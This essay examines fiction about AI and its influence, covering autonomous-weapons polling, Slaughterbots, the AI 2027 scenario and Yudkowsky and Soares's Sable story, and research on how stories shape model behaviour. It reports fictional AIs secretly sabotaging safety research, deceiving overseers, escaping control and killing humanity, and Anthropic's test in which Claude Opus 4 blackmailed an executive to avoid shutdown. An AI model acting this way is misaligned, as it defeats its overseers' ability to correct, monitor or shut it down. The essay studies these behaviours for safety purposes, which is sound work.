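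Even if the correlation between watching such films and opposing the weapons holds up, it does not show that the films caused the opposition. Viewers choose their own films, and fans may also read more about technology or differ in other ways that affect their views. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the order of the questions, which provides better evidence. It suggests that reminding fans of films made them answer more negatively, at least for the few minutes of the survey. But the reminder may only have brought to mind views they already held. A majority of Americans opposed the weapons, including many who were not fans and whom the reminder did not affect.

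Young and Carpenter conclude that the public's worry comes mostly from "legitimate fears over the weapons themselves". When they asked people to explain their answers in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Many wrote about moral judgment, or about who would answer for a mistake. This is good evidence against the idea that activists had talked the public into a panic, but weaker evidence about the films, because people often don't know where their opinions come from. By 2013 almost every American adult had grown up with stories about murderous machines or lived with them for decades. If those stories had made everyone slightly more fearful, comparing Americans with each other would not reveal it.

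Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision in the laws of war, people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers their case. Human Rights Watch and the campaign cite polls to argue that autonomous weapons offend that conscience. Their argument would look weaker if the polls had mainly measured people's memories of a film.

### Four countries and the fear of other people

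Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) extended the question beyond the United States in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*. In the winter of 2022–23, they surveyed just over 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. They asked about four of Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears: dominance, uprising, gratification and alienation, with alienation recast as doubts about what makes us human.

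Most respondents knew these stories. In all four countries, they most often named dominance, the story of smarter weapons, as an influence on their thinking. Uprising, the story of the *Terminator* films, came second except in Japan, where a third of respondents said none of the four stories had influenced them. Only 9% said so in India, where more than a quarter also named other stories, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*, which have uprisings too.

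The survey then asked whether fiction had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons, and how.

| Country | Has fiction influenced your view of regulation? | "I don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| France | 39% yes | 58% |
| India | 57% yes | 50% |
| Japan | 51% unsure | 76% |
| United States | 51% yes | 42% |

Many people who reported an influence evidently could not describe it. Among the Indian respondents, 15% gave invalid answers, some apparently written by AI. The Indian figures imply that at least a fifth of that sample reported an influence but gave no usable explanation. Most of those who did explain favored regulation without mentioning a story. One French respondent seemed to treat Asimov's Laws as already in force and found it distressing that the military was ready to violate them.

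When people described their worries in their own words, they wrote less about machines rebelling than Bode and colleagues had expected. They feared that the weapons would malfunction or that bad people would use them, a fear especially common among Americans. The researchers suggest that the Terminator "might be less influential than widely assumed". In Japan, most of those who gave an opinion disliked the weapons, and some objected to all war. Any affection for robots that Astro Boy inspired therefore does not seem to extend to armed ones.

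The study explored how people talk about these weapons. It includes no statistical tests and can't establish what caused anyone's opinion. Participants also had to work out which stories had influenced them, which is hard to do. Even so, the study usefully shows that people in four very different countries could recognize the uprising story and still worry more about human beings.

### Slaughterbots

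That fear is the subject of *Slaughterbots*, a film of under eight minutes. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, released it in November 2017. The computer scientist Stuart Russell developed it with the institute, and Stewart Sugg directed it. Russell disliked that press pictures of the Terminator made the weapons look like a distant fantasy about conscious machines, and the film shows weapons that are not conscious, in the near future.

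The short film *Slaughterbots* opens at a product launch, where a cheerful executive shows the audience a palm-sized drone with a camera, face recognition and three grams of explosive. The drone flies at a dummy and blows a hole in its forehead, and the audience applauds. He says a planeload of them could kill half a city, "the bad half". In the news reports that follow, drones get into the Capitol and kill senators from only one party. Others attack students at universities around the world, picking out those who shared a video exposing official corruption. Nobody knows who sent them. Stuart Russell then appears as himself and says that the film combines technologies that already exist.

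This is still a release story, because the makers lose control of the drones by selling them. But the drones never disobey. Each one kills only the person it was sent to kill, and the surprise is who gives the orders. This thought experiment is a good answer to the claim that more precise weapons must be more humane, because a weapon that can tell one person from another can also be used to kill people for their opinions.

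Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the film that December in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. He accepted that someone could build a small drone of this kind but disputed the rest of the plot. He argued that governments had shown no interest in mass-producing such drones to slaughter civilians and would develop defenses against them. Governments also generally kept their most dangerous weapons away from terrorists, he wrote, and terrorists could not otherwise launch attacks on the scale shown. He thought the film tried to frighten people into supporting a treaty that would not stop a terrorist.

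Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues replied in the same magazine the next month. They pointed out that military research on drone swarms was already under way, and that nobody had a defense that could protect a whole city. Governments had also failed to keep assault rifles out of the hands of militias. They agreed that a treaty could not prevent someone from building a few drones at home, but argued that it could prevent production by the million, which the killings in the film depend on.

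The reply is convincing about the purpose of a treaty, since a ban can work against factories even if it cannot stop people from building weapons in garages. It does less to show that the events in the film are likely. The film leaves out every defense and every failed attack because they would weaken the drama, and a viewer who treats it as a forecast is relying on fictional evidence just as much as someone who cites Skynet. The film's technology has proved more realistic than its plot. Nine years later, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely.

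### Where the talks stand

Campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in November 2017, during the first meeting of a formal group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Governments had agreed to set up the group the year before, so the film can't have prompted its creation. The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

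The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. In October, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from a Peruvian ambassador, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

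The UN conference that had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without starting negotiations. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The campaign counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. Tegmark complained that governments had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

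Nothing in this record suggests that *The Terminator* or *Slaughterbots* changed a government's position. American officials have mentioned the Terminator, which is the weakest kind of evidence of influence, and the campaign's name helped it get press coverage. But the scientists who first raised the alarm were reacting to real military robots. The countries that resist a treaty are among those developing the weapons, and the consensus rule lets them block one no matter how many people in other countries fear the weapons.

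## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: warnings written as stories

In 2025, eight years after *Slaughterbots*, two groups of researchers wrote release stories about a larger danger, an AI that is smarter than its makers and has different goals. One group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. The other put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

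### From internal reports to a scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how a race to build human-level AI might unfold. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He had already written one story about the future, a scenario from August 2021. He got many things wrong in it, but more than a year before ChatGPT he foresaw AIs that reason step by step in text, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel.

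Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April. Eli Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of a forecasting project at RAND, and Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the others credit him with "the fun parts of the story". The group compares its work to the American military simulating a war over Taiwan, which is useful even if no single version comes true. They found most claims about the future too vague to check, so they gave dates and numbers.

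### The plot up to the vote

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AIs mainly to speed up its own research. Each generation helps build the next. By early 2026, an AI called Agent-1 lets the company improve its methods 50% faster than it could without AI. China responds by pooling its researchers and chips behind one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-1's successor, Agent-2.

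A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human and runs as 200,000 copies. It now thinks in long strings of numbers instead of English, which makes it faster, but people can't read the numbers, so it is much harder to supervise.

Agent-4 follows in September. It is better at AI research than anyone alive, and its copies make a year's progress every week. Training has rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for looking honest, so it treats the company's rules the way a chief executive treats irritating regulations. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3, which monitors it, notices that when researchers add random noise to Agent-4, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research. This would make sense if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage that work.

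The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind. Someone leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4, and readers choose which side wins.

That vote is the moment of release, although Agent-4 is not on sale and never leaves the company's computers. Agent-4 already runs most of the research and the company's cybersecurity. Earlier in the story, OpenBrain promises to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only release to outside customers as deployment, so the British government learns nothing. A real law that covered only products on the market would have the same gap.

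### Two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, and they come to depend on it. *AI 2027* avoids giving Agent-5 hypnotic powers and suggests that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. By 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people who warned about AI are ridiculed. The American and Chinese AIs replace themselves with a joint successor that supposedly serves both nations but really serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 people are in the way of its factories, so it kills nearly all of them within hours with a biological weapon and uses drones to kill the survivors.

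This ending fits the cautionary pattern but has almost no reckoning. Skynet and Colossus reveal themselves as soon as they can, whereas this AI waits for years because waiting makes success more certain. Until the day it attacks, it resembles Asimov's Machines. If the authors are right that such an AI would wait, years of good behavior after a release would be poor evidence of safety.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee first cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate. Outside experts then question the copies separately until their answers conflict. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which is weaker but has to reason in readable English. With its help, researchers find a training method that instils the right goals. By April 2028 they have a superintelligent AI, which strikes a bargain with its untrustworthy Chinese counterpart. Disease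 and poverty recede, and people begin to settle the solar system.

The slowdown ending fits the hopeful pattern in an unusual way, because the makers' fear is entirely justified and they overcome it by acting on it. Unlike *Astro Boy*, the Culture novels and *Her*, this story is largely about makers who find a fault and decide to wait, though not for long. When they build the superintelligence, AIs have written most of the evidence that it is safe, and some staff are begging for more time. The settlement also leaves ten to twenty executives and officials in control of the AIs, and *AI 2027* does not resolve whether they give up this power.

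They also warn that neither ending is a recommendation. In July 2026 they published their recommendation as another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarize as a verified deal between America and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo".

### Which parts are estimates and which are plot

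AI 2027 was written one period at a time, each following from the last, until it reached an ending. Its authors then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They also took comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs and decide what each would do next.

AI 2027's forecast of a superhuman coder extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures how long programming tasks would take a skilled person and finds the longest tasks that an AI can complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AIs would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person years. AI 2027 then adjusts for the differences between METR's tasks and real work.

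Other parts of the scenario have much less behind them.

| Part of the scenario | Basis |
|---|---|
| Computing power and AI abilities to the end of 2026 | Mostly trends extended in a straight line |
| AIs that surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027 | A rough middle guess, which could be about five times too fast or too slow |
| The theft of Agent-2 | A judgment that no American company could stop China by then; the date and method are invented |
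| Agent-4's goals | One hypothesis among several, chosen because the story needed one |
| The leak and the 6–4 vote | Plot |
| The slowdown ending | The authors' best guess at how people could stay in control from the same starting point |

The two endings therefore carry different weight as forecasts. The authors say they wrote the race ending without aiming at any particular conclusion. In the other ending, they were aiming for a good outcome, which they found harder to write, and they had to make what they call optimistic assumptions about the technical work.

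### The invented AI called Sable

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which features an invented AI, although Yudkowsky had warned in 2007 against arguing from invented events. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for the institute in 2022, "death with dignity", in what was ostensibly an April Fools' joke. He and Soares wrote the book to reach a wider audience. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the institute believes the public is tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if someone put the case bluntly.

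The first part of the book argues that companies cannot choose what an AI will end up wanting, because they grow AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece. It argues that an AI far more capable than people would pursue its own aims at our expense and win. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that the authors regard losing control of such a machine as the default outcome and an "easy call."

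The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarized by SuperSummary, is a story about a company called Galvanic that has just finished training a reasoning model called Sable. Unlike earlier AIs, Sable has a long-term memory, thinks better the more computers it runs on, and does not reason in a human language. Galvanic leaves it to work on a set of mathematics problems for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time Sable works out that it has aims of its own. Galvanic has safeguards, but their past success has made it complacent. Sable gradually escapes the company's control, causes a pandemic that comes in several waves, and finally kills everyone.

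Yudkowsky and Soares present their story as only one example of how a disaster might happen. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. For example, a beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. *AI 2027* uses the same comparison to explain why its later chapters are guesses.

The story helps with one step of the argument. Many people doubt that a program without a body could hurt anyone, and a coherent account of how it might get money, helpers and a pathogen counters the claim that this is impossible. The story doesn't support the premise that training produces hostile or indifferent aims, because the authors gave Sable its aims. The title also makes a claim about every company that might build such a machine, which a story about one invented company can't establish.

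The sudden leap in ability is the weakest premise. An unsigned review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls Sable's ability to think better on more machines a "plot device" that supplies the jump the argument needs. The reviewer finds it at least as plausible that people would gradually hand control to AIs because they are useful, which is close to what happens in the race ending of *AI 2027*. A more hostile piece, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticizes the book for offering parables where readers expect evidence. This criticism is unfair to the book's first part, which makes an argument that readers can assess without Sable. But the story alone gives readers no good reason to accept the book's conclusion.

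### What Vance said and what the Senate heard

The best-known government official to have read *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for a podcast published on 21 May 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Vance said he was worried about AI and, in a clip transcribed by Coconote, added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but he was fairly clearly referring to *AI 2027*, since Douthat had published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, six days earlier. When Douthat asked whether the government could order a pause if AI got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

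This meets only the lowest of the three standards of proof. Vance had already given a major speech on AI in Paris that February, so it does not show that the scenario drew his attention to the subject. No one has documented a question he put to officials afterwards, as Kaplan documented Reagan's after *WarGames*. His answer about China repeats the argument that OpenBrain's leaders use to justify continuing. *AI 2027* may have made the danger more vivid to him, but a reader can conclude from it either that racing is fatal or that the other side is two months behind.

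Documented citations by legislators are harder to find, for both the scenario and the book. The clearest sign of interest in Congress is that a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, invited Kokotajlo to testify on 30 September 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo put the chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He told the senators that people would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs. The same comparison appears in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's staff understand their AIs about as well as the board understands the staff, so the senators heard part of the scenario as expert testimony. But the invitation is weak evidence that the story itself had any effect, because Kokotajlo's work at OpenAI and resignation from it were reason enough to call him as a witness.

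### How the dates have moved

Many readers took the title as a prediction that the decisive events would happen in 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but even the most likely year can have a low probability. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes that the authors' *medians*, the dates by which each gave the events an even chance of happening, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The story uses 2027 partly because it was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

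The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two men's median forecasts for when an AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
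| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. They mostly compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was.

The estimates then moved back towards earlier dates. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and judged that real-world progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in Defense One, in *‘I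 was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year.

One would expect these changes from forecasters who respond to evidence, but the story could not change with them. Its title still names one year, 2027, and anyone who reads it today finds the same events in the same months as Vance did.

### What each added detail costs

The main objection to scenarios is that every added detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. Three invented steps show how quickly this happens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some company automates its AI research by 2030. If it does, suppose there is a 40% chance that a foreign government steals the resulting AI. If both of those things happen, suppose there is a 30% chance that an employee leaks a warning to the press. The chance of all three is

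0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

The first step alone is dry and has an even chance of coming true. The full version, with a spy and a whistleblower, feels more plausible but is only about one-eighth as likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term *conjunction fallacy* for judging a detailed event more probable than a plainer one that includes it. *AI 2027* contains hundreds of details, so the chance that all of them come true is practically zero.

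Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast about AI safety research. He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working through even when they are improbable. He puts the probability of the particular goals that the story gives its AI at perhaps 10–20%.

But a disaster can be much more likely than any one story about it. Suppose that any company that automates its research has a 20% chance of losing control, with or without a theft or a leak. The probability that the invented story happens and ends in disaster is then 6% × 20%, or 1.2%. The probability of a disaster by any route that begins with automated research is 50% × 20%, or 10%. It would be badly overconfident to expect the exact story, but a reader who dismisses the danger because the story is so unlikely underestimates it by a factor of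 about eight.

*AI 2027* could drop the theft and the leak and still have an AI that deceives its makers, but its catastrophic ending depends on the AI's hidden aims, so a skeptic should concentrate on those. The slowdown ending is more fragile because the vote, the lie detection, and the new training method must go right in turn, and the committee must not abuse its position.

### What a concrete story brings into the open

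Defenders of scenarios reply that a general warning leaves its assumptions unstated. "AI could escape our control" sounds reasonable to many people but gives them nothing to check. The tabletop exercises for *AI 2027* forced decisions on questions that such warnings leave open, and several of those decisions turned out to matter.

*AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will spot bad aims much more easily, and the whole story should be "more optimistic". A government that read this passage could ask companies whether anyone can still read what their models are thinking.

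*AI 2027* also assumes one dominant American company, OpenBrain, an assumption that no longer looked right by early 2026. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. That makes a pause harder to arrange, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a domestic rival before China catches up.

Dates and numbers also let people find mistakes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to about 75%. By August 2026 they had also found two clear misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects, and results had hardly changed in the survey they had chosen to measure public concern about AI.

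These grades cover the part of the scenario that came from extending trends. A correct forecast about coding is little evidence of whether an AI will scheme against its makers, and the early successes could easily lead readers to trust the ending too much. The authors encourage people to challenge the scenario. They offered prizes for rival scenarios and asked Anthropic and OpenAI, whose plans they think resemble the slowdown ending, to write ten pages on how the companies expect things to go well.

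The Sable story can be useful in the same way, even to people who reject it. In it, the AI's ability leaps overnight, which gave critics something definite to dispute. The book's title alone leaves open whether the danger depends on such a leap.

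## Stories about AI written by language models, and models trained on such stories

People wrote all the stories discussed so far, but *language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fiction about AI too. Companies train these models on large collections of text that include novels, film summaries and essays about killer robots. Researchers have compared the models' stories with human ones and tested whether texts about good or bad AIs change how a model behaves.

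### The Pygmalion experiment

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a first-century Latin poem, the sculptor Pygmalion carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with her. He marries the statue after Venus brings it to life. Before the twentieth century, writers mostly retold the myth as a story about art. Later writers have tended to make the sculptor a scientist or engineer and to give the creation a will of her own, like Samantha's in *Her*.

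*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) used this myth to compare human and machine storytelling. In June 2019, 250 American crowdworkers each wrote a short text continuing a story. Half started from an opening in which a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it, and half from one in which someone other than the creator falls in love with it. In March 2023, Beguš gave the same openings to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected 40 stories from each model.

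The models repeatedly wrote much the same story. It typically begins "Once upon a time" in an invented city of the future, where a brilliant scientist builds a humanoid that nobody can tell from a person. The story dwells on how unusual the romance between human and humanoid is, and usually treats it as a sign of social progress. The romance rarely fails, and the story closes with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries". GPT-4 was occasionally more inventive, writing about a scientist who wants to become immortal to stay with his creation and, in one plot, about blackmail.

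The crowdworkers also wrote mainly about love, but their characters more often had a reason to want an artificial partner. Loneliness is a theme in 25 of their stories and grief in 11. In one, a man gets a copy of the woman he lost in a fire and buys her the same jeans and sweaters, and she comes to resent being "less real" than other people. In another, a man spends seven years telling an android about his past and then dies in his sleep. She calls the fire department, erases everything she has learned from him, and ends up as a nanny in his son's house. In a third, a woman builds the perfect man and a man builds the perfect woman, but the two creations meet while shopping and leave their makers for each other.

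Beguš found loneliness, loss and violence only in the human stories. Chance is unlikely to explain this, at least for loneliness. People wrote about loneliness in one story out of ten, and at that rate it would have appeared in about eight of the models' 80 stories.

The openings pushed every writer toward romance, but the human writers still found ways for it to go wrong. The typical GPT story gets its tension from how odd the couple is, so it leaves out what a release story needs, which is a test of whether the scientist can control the creation.

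Both models are now long out of date. Beguš also told them only to continue the story, so her results describe what they wrote without being asked for better writing. She adjusted the settings slightly, but this made no real difference.

### Newer models and quiet endings

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt specified only a nationality and a length. For almost every country, the model produced the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people are losing touch with tradition, and resolves the problem by organizing a community event. In one story for Ghana, young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. The stories played down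 real conflicts and included almost no romance.

These stories restore the past, whereas those in Beguš's experiment celebrate a new kind of couple as progress. The models' stories don't always favor technology. But in both sets the conflict is mild and usually ends in harmony.

*StoryScope* (Jenna Russell, Rishanth Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on a larger scale. The researchers had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories by human authors. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from those prompts. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions, such as how often the plot jumps in time, about every human and machine-written story. The models' stories scored about 20% higher than the human ones for moralizing on a five-point scale, and they differed in other ways that matter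 for stories about AI.

| Feature of the story | Models | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist's choices settle the outcome | 69% | 46% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |

Models newer than GPT-4 evidently still spell out a moral, although about half of the human narrators explain the theme too. The figure for acceptance does not measure happy endings, because a character can come to accept a death or a defeat. Gemini, for example, gave 88% of its stories a bleak and oppressive setting. The human authors were published writers, unlike Beguš's crowdworkers, and may be less conventional than most people would be.

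### Pleasing answers or old clichés

The models may write this way because of the later stages of their training, when people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model toward the answers raters prefer. Raters may well prefer stories that offend nobody and end peacefully.

The texts a model is trained on could also shape its stories. Rettberg and Wigers call language models "normalising" because a system that predicts likely words repeats common patterns and drops rare ones. They suggest that a model trained on self-published novels and scripts for Hallmark television films would probably follow their plots.

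None of the three studies can separate these explanations, because they all examine finished models, but there are some indirect clues. If models only repeated the clichés of fiction about AI, their stories would probably include more robot uprisings. GPT-4 also made the creator a woman in 21 of its 40 stories, compared with 10% of the crowdworkers' stories and hardly any in earlier literature. This suggests that OpenAI's later training changed what the model took from books, but GPT-4 also differed from older models in other ways. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same prompts to one model before and after the later stages of training.

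Russell and colleagues found that the models' stories differ from human ones in more than wording. They had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwrought prose. A program using only features such as plot and character still classified the stories as machine-written almost as reliably as before.

### How to study release stories directly

These studies don't directly measure how models write about releasing an AI. Beguš's openings contain a creation and a romance but no decision to release anything, and the other two studies cover fiction in general.

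A direct study could ask people and current models to continue the same opening, in which a team has built a powerful AI and must decide whether to let it act in the world. The opening should not mention danger or love, since either would push writers toward one kind of ending. Readers who don't know who wrote each story would record whether the makers hesitated, whether the machine surprised its makers, whether their fear was justified, and who was in control at the end.

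About 400 stories from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between, say, 50% and 40% ending in disaster. The study should include the same model before and after the later stages of training, to test the explanation about pleasing answers. Human stories would be the hardest to collect. Beguš collected hers before crowdworkers could ask a chatbot to write them, and anyone repeating her experiment now would have to watch people write to make sure they didn't use one.

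### Whether models copy fictional AIs

A language model first learns to predict text, and its makers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. In the first stage, called *pretraining*, the training text includes many stories in which AIs deceive people or refuse to be switched off. If someone later tells the model that it is an AI in a similar situation, it might continue the plot as those stories did.

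*Misalignment* means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) gave the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" to the idea that training a model on text about misaligned AI may make it misaligned. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* suggests that models may be generalizing from one plot in particular, in which an AI's goals diverge from those of its creators. Most cautionary stories about AI have this plot.

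The best-known example comes from a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An AI monitors a fictional company's email and finds that the executive about to shut the AI down is having an affair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

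In *Teaching Claude Why*, a more technical account from the company, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in its safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of chats, so it had not prepared the model to act by itself with tools such as email. They think the model treated the unfamiliar prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations about AIs, which it "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a similar test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since the company had trained the model to behave well as Claude.

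The Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) omits both the qualifier "most likely" and the gap in training. The article quotes Anthropic's broader phrase, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would cover essays and news reports as well as novels.

### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write stories about AIs that live up to Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. Many of the stories showed an AI getting through an ordinary difficult conversation, and none were about blackmail. The narration described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions, because the researchers wanted the model trained on the stories to learn the reasoning.

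Training on such stories reduced misbehavior in Anthropic's tests. When the researchers combined stories with documents about the constitution, the rate of blackmail in one experiment fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used the methods in this research on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, partly because of a suspicion about science fiction.

The results show that stories can make a model behave better, but not that earlier stories had made it behave worse. Training without fiction, on conversations in which the model advises people about ethical dilemmas, also cut misbehavior across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what the stories need to contain. They aimed for characters with good "mental health", but think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

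### Models that read more or less about AI

Testing whether texts about AI do harm requires training a model without them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most material about AI removed. For the other two, they added machine-written documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in risky situations, behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

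They then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. One scenario comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The model has to choose between doing the same and building a successor that shares its developers' goals. The added documents covered only some of the scenarios, so results on the rest show whether the models had learned anything more general.

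| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Bad choices fell when Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the training data, which is the most direct evidence that such text makes models behave worse. Adding more bad examples had a small effect, and only on scenarios that the documents covered. But when the researchers saved the bad examples for the end of pretraining, bad choices rose to 73% on those scenarios and 68% on the others, so the timing matters a great deal.

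The researchers then trained all the models as assistants and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had read extra bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary model, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behavior before later training can easily suppress it. If so, a company that removed every depiction of evil machines from its training text could make its models harder to correct.

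The experiment does not separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI, because the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as stories about hostile machines. When Tice and colleagues tried adding only fiction, the results were disappointing. One set of 5,219 old stories, rewritten to include a kind AI (*Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, for example), helped far less than the documents about risky situations. The researchers suggest that too much of each story is plot and scenery, and that their small models could not apply lessons from such stories to a decision about being shut down.

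Anthropic had more success with fiction than Tice and colleagues did, but it used larger models, different stories and different tests, so nobody yet knows which difference mattered. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting on a real computer system.

### Learning from human characters

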